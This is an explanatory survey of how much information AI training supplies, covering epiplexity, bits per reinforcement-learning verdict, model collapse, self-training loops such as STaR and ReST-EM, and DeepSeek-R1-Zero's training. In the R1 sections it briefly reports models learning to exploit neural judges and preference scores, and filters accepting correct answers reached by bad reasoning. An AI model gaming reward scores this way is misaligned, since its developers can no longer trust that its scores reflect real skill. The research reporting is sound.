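The proofs in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* support a weaker conclusion than its experiments do. The theorem about random number generators shows that computation can create apparent randomness, which a learner can't use. For learnable structure, Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Under this bound, doubling the length might add only a fixed number of bits. They call this a very modest amount, far below what they estimate for some natural data. The claim that computation can create a lot of learnable structure therefore rests on experiments such as the one with rule 54.

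High epiplexity also does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final board, and the other reversed the order. The reversed format is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position, and the measured epiplexity was higher for this format. After fine-tuning, models trained on the reversed format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

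The amount of structure left to learn also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, considers a risk model that learns about financial crises from simulated data. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the data can fall sharply, since the code already explains how the data arose. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) notes that epiplexity describes the structure available in principle, which an actual training run may fail to find or may find only very inefficiently.

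*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an earlier measure that also takes computation into account, predictive V-information, under which calculation can likewise "create" usable information. Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits the computation used to run a model but not the computation used to find it, so it may count predictions from a model that would take too much computation to train. The choice of measure affects how much information a dataset is measured as having. Under both, the gain comes from computation that the learner could not have done itself.

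### Consequences and new facts

Because a model's computation is limited, it can gain by working out consequences that were, in a sense, already in the seed material. The data processing inequality still applies, so this calculation cannot supply facts that the seed material does not imply.

The rules of mathematics have many consequences that no one has worked out yet. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the work of Finzi and colleagues, gives the example of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A short program can test every possible string of characters and keep those that Lean accepts. Given enough time, it would print every theorem that Lean can verify. All of those theorems follow from a fixed set of rules, but a mathematician who knows the rules doesn't automatically know which conjectures are on the list, and so learns something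 new by finding a proof.

A program that learns Go only through self-play could never work out who won the 2016 match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The rules allow either player to win, so the program would generate the same games whether Lee had won 4–1 or lost 1–4, as he did. Somebody would have to look up the result. More generally, computation alone cannot settle a claim if the same seed material could exist in a world where the claim is true and in one where it is false.

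Many practical questions involve both. A collection of medical papers might imply that a drug for one disease should help with another, and a model could notice the connection before any doctor did. But whether the drug helps may depend on facts about the body that none of the papers contain, and then only a trial can answer the question.

The boundary is hard to locate for a language model because nobody knows everything that trillions of tokens of text imply. There may be a great deal left to work out. Go is an unusually favourable case for Amodei's argument because everything about perfect play follows from the rules.

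### How much one verdict tells the model

A training loop can obtain new information by having something judge the model's attempts. The verdict may add a fact from outside, as when an experiment fails. It may also reveal a consequence that the model could not work out, such as who wins a complicated game. In either case, a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the average is

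H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. When a model fails 99 times out of 100, another failure tells it almost nothing. A success would be worth 6.6 bits, but it rarely happens.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, compares this with showing the model the correct answer, as pretraining does. The correct answer provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that answer.

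| Probability of the correct answer | Verdict on the model's own attempt | Correct answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Above a probability of 0.5, Patel's formulas give the verdict a higher value than the answer. That cannot be right as a comparison of the two kinds of feedback, because anyone who has the correct answer can also check whether an attempt matched it. The formulas cross because one measures the surprise of a single outcome and the other averages over two. At low probabilities, seeing the answer does have a very large advantage.

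That matters because a model has to get through the low success rates first. Patel assumes, from the power laws that describe pretraining, that each tenfold increase in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take as much as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and in the earlier stretch nearly every attempt fails and provides little information. Self-play in a game like Go avoids this problem because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50 per cent at every skill level, and each result provides the most information at that rate.

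### Counting the bits in a training run

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) uses the data processing inequality to limit how much a language model can learn from one attempt at a problem. It considers policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods commonly used for these models. Each update takes the change to the weights that would make the attempt more likely and multiplies it by the *advantage*, the difference between the attempt's reward and the average reward for that problem. The change to the weights depends only on the attempt, and only the advantage depends on the reward, so the update cannot carry more information about what earns a reward than the advantage does. If the advantage can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits, however long the attempt is.

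Schulman and colleagues assume that each attempt provides one bit of information. Their training run on MATH, a set of competition problems, used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. They apply the same count to the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and get 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

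If training adds so little information, a small set of numbers should be able to hold it. Schulman and colleagues tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. With about 3 million extra numbers, an 8-billion-weight Llama model reached the same peak performance in mathematics as it did when training could change every weight. This fits the argument but doesn't confirm the count, because 3 million numbers would also have been enough if each attempt had carried several bits.

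The limit of one bit may apply only to policy gradients. Schulman and colleagues note that a method that also learned to predict what the model observes could extract more from each attempt. One bit is also a maximum, since a model that never earns a reward gets zero bits from its attempts and learns nothing.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pretraining offers at most 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, reasoning models in 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a single verdict, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. The figure falls as tasks get longer, to below one millionth of a bit per token for tasks that need a million tokens.

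Ord's figures are also upper limits, and a model may learn far less in either kind of training. He adds that partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and that some bits are much more useful than others. For example, the exact wording of a hasty online comment takes many bits to record but is of little use. Since reinforcement learning has plainly produced large improvements, Ord suspects that its low information rate limits how broadly models improve. They may become very good at the tasks in their training without improving much on others.

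### Why a few bits can be enough

Twenty bits can pick out one item from a list of about a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. So if a model can already carry out many approaches to a problem, a little feedback can be enough to identify the one that works. Twenty bits would be far too few to describe that approach to a model that couldn't already carry it out.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a related argument in reply to Ord and Patel. Every bit of a reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining concerns other things, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. The essay supports this argument with the observation that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. It also notes that reinforcement learning outperforms repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts. Fine-tuning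 provides a signal on every token, so by a simple count of bits it should do much better. The essay calls its explanation speculative and does not measure how much of the pretraining signal is irrelevant to a given task. But the two observations are enough to show that bits per token is a poor predictor of improvement on a particular task.

The essay agrees with Patel that reinforcement learning works when the model needs only a small change, and that it could not teach a model a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage called *mid-training*, in which the model trains on text that resembles the desired behaviour until it succeeds often enough for the rewards to be informative. If people wrote that text, it is also outside information, and it may contain far more bits than the rewards that follow.

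More detailed feedback would also help. *sft v rl* (2025), a technical note on Schulman's argument, treats giving one verdict per attempt as a design choice. With a separate reward for each token, the maximum information would grow with the length of the attempt. But something would have to judge every token, and an unreliable judge would add errors along with the extra information.

AlphaGo Zero got detailed feedback from its own search, without relying on a person or another model. The search supplied a target probability for every possible move in every position, while the results of the first 4.9 million games carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes. A language model that gets a single grade at the end of a long answer lacks such detailed feedback, and one that trains on its own text with no judge gets no feedback.

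## Model collapse: training on unchecked output

When each model trains only on unchecked text from the previous model, information about the original data can't increase from one round to the next, because of the data processing inequality. In practice it decreases, and the resulting loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, brought the term to a wide audience through the journal *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has hardly any variety. They trace both to three kinds of error that build up over the rounds:

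- *Sampling error.* A finite sample rarely matches the proportions of its source exactly. Shumailov and colleagues consider this the main cause.
- *Limited capacity.* The model may be unable to represent the data. A single bell curve can't fit data with two peaks, however much of it there is.
- *Training error.* The training procedure may miss the best fit even if the model could represent it.

### Why rare cases vanish first

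Suppose one text in every thousand is about a certain rare disease, and a model reproduces the proportions of its training data perfectly. If it writes 1,000 texts for the next round, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease. A successor that copies the new proportions will never write about it, and no later round can bring it back. A topic that fills one text in ten has practically no chance of disappearing in a single round, but its share drifts up and down, and over enough rounds every topic except one reaches zero. (A real language model never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, so its losses are more gradual.)

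The normal distribution, or bell curve, allows an exact calculation. It has a mean and a variance σ², which measures its spread. Draw n numbers from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean m and variance s² that make the sample most probable:

m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Because m comes from the same numbers, it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and s² is slightly too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ². If the next round draws n numbers from the fitted curve, and so on, the expected variance after t rounds is

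(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²

After 100 rounds, about 37 per cent of the variance remains on average with n = 100, and 99 per cent with n = 10,000. A few runs keep much more variance by chance, which raises the average. With n = 100, the median run has only about 13 per cent left.

Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, because each round multiplies it by a random factor. For example, a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves the variance 1 per cent lower (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). The mean also drifts, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the first round when n = 100, and nothing corrects the drift.

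### The 2024 experiment

For a test on language, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a model with 125 million weights that Meta released in 2022 and that was small for its time. Fine-tuning it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered its *perplexity* on test articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. The fine-tuned model then wrote a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training set, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. The next model trained on that dataset and wrote another, and so on up to the ninth generation. The researchers ran the whole sequence five times.

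In runs that kept none of the original data, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. It worsened only slightly in runs where each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data. But those runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of keeping original data.

On the whole, the later models' text became more predictable to the first model, but it also included a growing number of passages that the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval English churches, the first generation after the original model mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

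The experiment probably exaggerates the speed of the decline. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step. This favours predictable text, so it removes more variety than sampling error alone would. They thought the repeated phrases it produced might be causing the collapse, so they also penalised repetition, but perplexity doubled compared with the original runs.

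### Replacing the data or adding to it

The internet data used to train a model is still available afterward. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of repeatedly training models on synthetic data. One replaces the data with fresh synthetic data in every round, and the other adds the synthetic data to everything collected so far, including the original data. They trained small language models from scratch in each round on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. The table gives the models' loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

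| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data replaced | Round 4, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The accumulated datasets were also larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on purely synthetic datasets of the same size. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose, to 2.18, so size alone does not explain the difference. Loss also depended on how the models generated text. After ten rounds of replacement, it reached 2.91 with ordinary sampling but 9.85 with a setting that strongly favours probable tokens. This supports the suspicion that beam search sped up the collapse of OPT-125m.

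Loss fell slightly when data accumulated, but the models also trained for longer, so this is weak evidence that they learned anything from the synthetic stories. Trained on a fifth of the stories, the GPT-2 model had a loss of 2.56 after one pass over the original data, and 2.28 after one pass over the original data plus three synthetic sets. Three passes over the original data took less training than that and gave a loss of 1.99. The "original" stories were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

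Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs by giving each a weight. Each round adds n examples with random noise of variance σ². The expected error of the first model is

σ²d / (n − d − 1)

and after t rounds this is multiplied by a factor that depends on the data.

| What round t trains on | Factor | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
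| n examples from the latest model | t | 100 |
| t × n examples from the latest model | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t | 5.2 |
| All examples so far, including the original ones | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t² | 1.6 |

When data accumulate, the noise that round i introduces affects only a fraction 1/i of the examples at that point, so it adds 1/i² times the first model's squared error. These multiples add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The error therefore can't grow without limit, but the synthetic data never improves on the first model, because the sum never falls below 1.

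Accumulation also worked for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. Its loss stayed roughly constant over eight rounds. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates faces, where the error still rose slowly. The model stopped producing faces with glasses and other accessories, so it lost rare details first even though the original photographs were still in the training set.

### When 1 per cent of synthetic data is too much

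Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse. They also study linear regression, but they mix real and synthetic examples in a single round of training. When the total number of examples N is large compared with the number of inputs, the error on real data is about

σ²d/N + p²c²

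where p is the share of synthetic data and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic examples differs from the true one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not, so it sets a floor.

Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. With 1 per cent synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, which the first term reaches at a million examples. Below that size, the synthetic data makes little difference. With 10 per cent, the floor is 0.01, which the first term reaches at 10,000 examples. The "as little as 1 per cent" claim therefore applies to very large datasets, though the biggest language models do train on datasets that large.

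This result and the one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues rest on different assumptions about the flaw in the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the flaw fixed while the dataset grows without limit. In the accumulating loop, the flaw comes from a model that learned from n real examples, so it shrinks as n grows. The two groups also use different standards for collapse. After a hundred rounds of accumulation, the error is 1.6 times its starting value, which counts as avoiding collapse if collapse means error that grows without limit. But the same number of real examples would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting value, so the loop has collapsed by the standard of *Strong Model Collapse*.

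The evidence from language models is weaker than the mathematics. Dohmatob and colleagues mixed real stories with ones written by a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters, and found that moderate amounts of synthetic text made models improve more slowly as training data was added. They expect improvement to level off eventually but did not observe this. They also tested two remedies in the regression setting. The first gives synthetic examples less weight, but the best weight approached zero as the dataset grew. The second regenerates the synthetic data with each improved model. Error then fell at the normal rate, but remained higher than after training on the real portion of the data alone.

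### How accurate a verifier must be

None of these set-ups throws bad examples away. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, added a verifier that decides which synthetic examples to keep. Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. The generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correct answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a model trained on what remains becomes perfectly accurate if

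p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if p is larger. The condition means that the correct answers the verifier keeps must outnumber the wrong ones. With no verifier, ψ equals φ and the limit is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises the limit to 0.75, so the generator can be wrong almost three times out of four. Only the ratio matters. A verifier that discards half the correct answers but nine-tenths of the wrong ones does even better, with a limit of 0.83, although the generator has to produce more answers to fill the dataset.

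Feng and colleagues tested this with transformers that estimate the eigenvalues of small matrices. The generator learned from 200,000 examples, and 20.2 per cent of its answers were within 1 per cent of the correct values. A model trained on ten million of its unchecked answers did worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model still beat the generator when the researchers made the verifier let through up to about 54 per cent of the wrong answers.

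The theory requires a better verifier than that, one that lets through less than 25 per cent of the wrong answers when the generator is wrong 80 per cent of the time. The discrepancy probably arises because many wrong answers were near misses, since 66.9 per cent of the generator's answers were within 2 per cent of the correct values. In the theory, a wrong answer is the opposite of the right one, and a model learns nothing useful from it.

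The second test used news summaries, which have no single correct answer. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on an eighth of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. Training on these gave better results than training on the entire professional set. However, selecting them required all 307,000 professional summaries, so the method needed just as much outside information, and the final test measured the same word overlap used for selection.

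Other models were less predictable as judges. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select summaries worked about as well as picking at random. Selecting the summaries to which Llama 2 gave the highest probability worked better, and the model trained on them beat the original generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the additional articles, which supplied outside information, and to a preference for examples that are easy to learn. On the eigenvalue task, where there was no such help, the generator gained nothing by choosing among its own candidate answers.

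The theory assumes that the verifier's decisions on different examples are independent, but a real verifier may make the same mistake every time. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies repeated rounds of linear regression with a verifier that may be biased. Filtering can improve the model in the short term by reducing random error, but it also introduces the verifier's bias, which further rounds with the same verifier can't average out. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) proposes selecting an image generator's training images for variety, using their entropy, and reports better images and less memorisation of the training set.

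### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three concern error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, and growth without limit. Four concern the output: shrinking variance, the loss of rare cases, the loss or blurring of distinct groups, and the appearance of things that never occur in real data. The eighth is a change in how quickly additional data improves a model.

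Researchers differ enough on what counts as collapse to draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulating data, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

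Schaeffer and colleagues find similar shifts within the work of Shumailov and colleagues. In a 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's, which is a real loss but not growth without limit. In the theorem about normal distributions, the expected distance from the original does grow without limit, but this happens because the mean wanders, not because rare cases disappear.

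They also object that warnings about collapse seldom include a timescale. If a model only copies the proportions in its training data, the expected number of rounds before one outcome remains grows with the size of the sample. They argue that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing. But that argument concerns the last stage of collapse, and the rarest cases can disappear in the first round.

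Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely as long as developers keep the real data and add to it. They accept that models will lose rare cases, but say nobody knows how many or how quickly. Two of the four authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this isn't a fully independent check of that paper's result.

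Despite the argument over definitions, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and possible when even a small proportion of the data is synthetic. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes model collapse from what happens when a model repeatedly processes its own output with no further training. In that case, the variety of sentences can increase. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) measures separate skills in school mathematics instead of using a single score, and uses the model's failures to decide what new data to generate.

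The loss of rare cases matters most for languages with little written text. *Position: The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) agrees that the most dramatic results often come from the unrealistic practice of replacing all the data, but argues that generated text can easily outweigh real text in these languages. Filtering may make this worse, because a program meant to remove synthetic or low-quality text can mistakenly delete authentic text that is unusual.

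## Language models trained on their own correct answers

When a mathematics problem has an answer key, a program can use little compute to compare the model's final answer with the key and discard every solution with a wrong final answer. Training on the remaining solutions avoids most of the damage caused by training on unchecked output. However, the program checks only the final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

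### The STaR loop

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built a training loop around this check. It started with GPT-J, a publicly available language model with 6 billion weights, thousands of questions that had answers but no worked solutions, and a few worked examples (ten for the common-sense questions).

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes out its reasoning and an answer.
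2. A program keeps the solution if the answer matches the key.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The program keeps the new solution if it ends in that answer, but removes the hint, so the training example looks like an unaided solution.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on all the solutions the program kept. The fine-tuned model generates the solutions for the next round.

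Without the hints, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. A hint makes the reasoning easier to produce. For example, one question asks where people put their grapes just before checking out. A model given the answer "grocery cart" only has to explain why groceries would be in one.

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

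| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model scored nearly as high as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 30 times its size, which scored 73.0 per cent. On GSM8K, its score more than tripled, but it still got about nine in ten problems wrong after 36 rounds without hints and ten more with them.

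GPT-J improved most at addition. It got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right at the start, and 32 per cent after one round with hints. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5 per cent of sums with one to five digits right, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, GPT-J also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

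The filter works less well on CommonsenseQA because a guess among the five options is right about one time in five. Some of the solutions that passed only asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question. Sampling more varied attempts produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. The written steps also eventually became meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

### ReST-EM and the early plateau

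Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They dropped the hints because, in early tests, hints had led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Instead, the model made 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 64 at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The researchers checked the mathematics against an answer key and ran the programs on test cases. They kept at most ten solutions per problem, because otherwise a problem solved 30 times would have had 30 times the weight of one solved once.

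The largest model, PaLM 2-L, improved by 6.34 percentage points on MATH and 6.4 on APPS. Most of the gain came in the first round. On MATH, the model scored 41.0 per cent after the second round and 41.9 after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3 per cent, so repeating the loop helped by less than two points. On APPS, a second round lowered the score. Scores on the training problems kept rising on both benchmarks, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the models were overfitting to a small set of problems.

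Singh and colleagues found that a model scored higher when fine-tuned on its own correct solutions than on human ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, and another copy on one correct solution that the model had written for each question. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it already writes.

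### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: the model, the problems and the reward

STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune a model only on its correct answers and generate a whole dataset before each update. Reinforcement learning also uses the incorrect answers and updates the model after every batch. When a fixed program scores the answers, researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) credits open training recipes such as Tulu 3 with establishing the term.

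DeepSeek documented a large-scale case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* published that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them for each token. The base model had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek team skipped that stage for R1-Zero because it suspected that human examples would limit the problem-solving methods the model explored.

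The team lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, or 80,000 in all. But training took 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions, which the team describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions rather than the 80,000 listed, so the amount of outside material is unclear.

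The reward gives equal weight to accuracy and format. In mathematics, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. For programs, it depends on a set of test cases. The format reward requires the model to put its reasoning between two markers before it gives the answer. Neither part depends on whether the reasoning is sound. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, though proof checkers can solve this problem. It also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, having found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

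### The group-relative advantage

For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers. The *group-relative advantage* of answer i compares its reward rᵢ with those of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format, so only accuracy matters. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the four correct answers more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable.

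If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been 3.87, so rare successes have a larger effect. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing.

For each answer, the update tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

where A is the advantage. The ratio ρ is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, for example, the formula would offer no further benefit for making a good answer more than 1.2 times as probable in one batch. This prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much at once.

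D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty on D. For R1-Zero, β was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over the whole run.

Earlier work on language models mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the final reward from part of an answer. AlphaGo Zero relied on a similar prediction for Go positions. This prediction is difficult for long written solutions because the model may correct an early mistake several pages later. The second network is also usually about as large as the model, so dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH,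 PPO came close to the group-relative method after careful tuning, so the group-relative method's main benefit was practical.

### The rise on AIME and the growth in answer length

The team tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are much rarer than on a multiple-choice test. R1-Zero's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, quotes DeepSeek's score for the model as 71 per cent, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The press release for the *Nature* version, on Nature Asia, gives 77.9.

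The starting score of 15.6 per cent belongs to a base model that had not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base by more conventional methods, scored 39.2 per cent. Measured from that score, the gain is still very large, at about 39 points instead of 62.

The average length of R1-Zero's answers also grew during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero used more of the text to check earlier steps and try other approaches. The team counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

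In one solution that the team highlights, the model stopped partway through some algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and began to re-examine its steps. The team had not given it examples of this behavior when training R1-Zero. But the base model had seen a large amount of mathematical reasoning in pretraining, and the team acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. So the model may have learned to reason this way from text, and the rewards may only have made it do so more often.

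To test whether the gains depended on a base model trained on the output of reasoning models, the team used Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for a conventionally fine-tuned version. This suggests that the method doesn't need a base model with that exposure, but it doesn't show whether the gains exceed what the base model could already do given enough attempts.

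The team also influenced the length of the answers by raising the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, when both the score and the average length jumped. Part of the late improvement therefore came from letting the model use more computation on each problem.

The whole run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors for about 198 hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that would have cost $202,000, or about 4 cents for each of the 5.3 million answers. These figures exclude the cost of pretraining the base model.

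### The faults that led to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, though ARC Prize found little or no incoherence when it ran the model on ARC Prize's reasoning puzzles. A comparison with two other models from the same base shows that R1-Zero improved mainly at the kinds of task that earned rewards.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
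|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % correct | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among people | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests), % of comparisons won | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code), % correct | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

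DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults, with much more human work. The team took correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero and had people rewrite some in a more natural style. Another language model then rewrote further solutions to match, and people checked the results. After training on thousands of these examples, an intermediate model followed instructions better but scored only 59.0 per cent on AIME. The team attributes the low score to the small dataset.

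A stage of reinforcement learning brought the AIME score back up to 74.0 per cent. The reward included the proportion of words in the intended language to discourage language mixing, although a separate experiment indicated that this slightly reduced performance. The team then used much the same filter as STaR on a far larger scale. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.

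The final stage combined verifiable rewards with scores from networks that DeepSeek had trained to predict which answers people would prefer and which were unsafe. DeepSeek used the preference scores only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit flaws in the scores.

This extra work raised the AIME score only from 77.9 to 79.8 per cent, but it improved performance on general requests much more. So for problems with checkable answers, R1-Zero had already achieved most of the gain without any human-written solutions after pretraining, while turning it into a useful assistant took much more outside information.

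### When the model never succeeds

A group in which every answer is wrong gives the model nothing to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run on a task far beyond the base model's ability. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The program worked correctly, but no attempt succeeded, so every advantage was zero.

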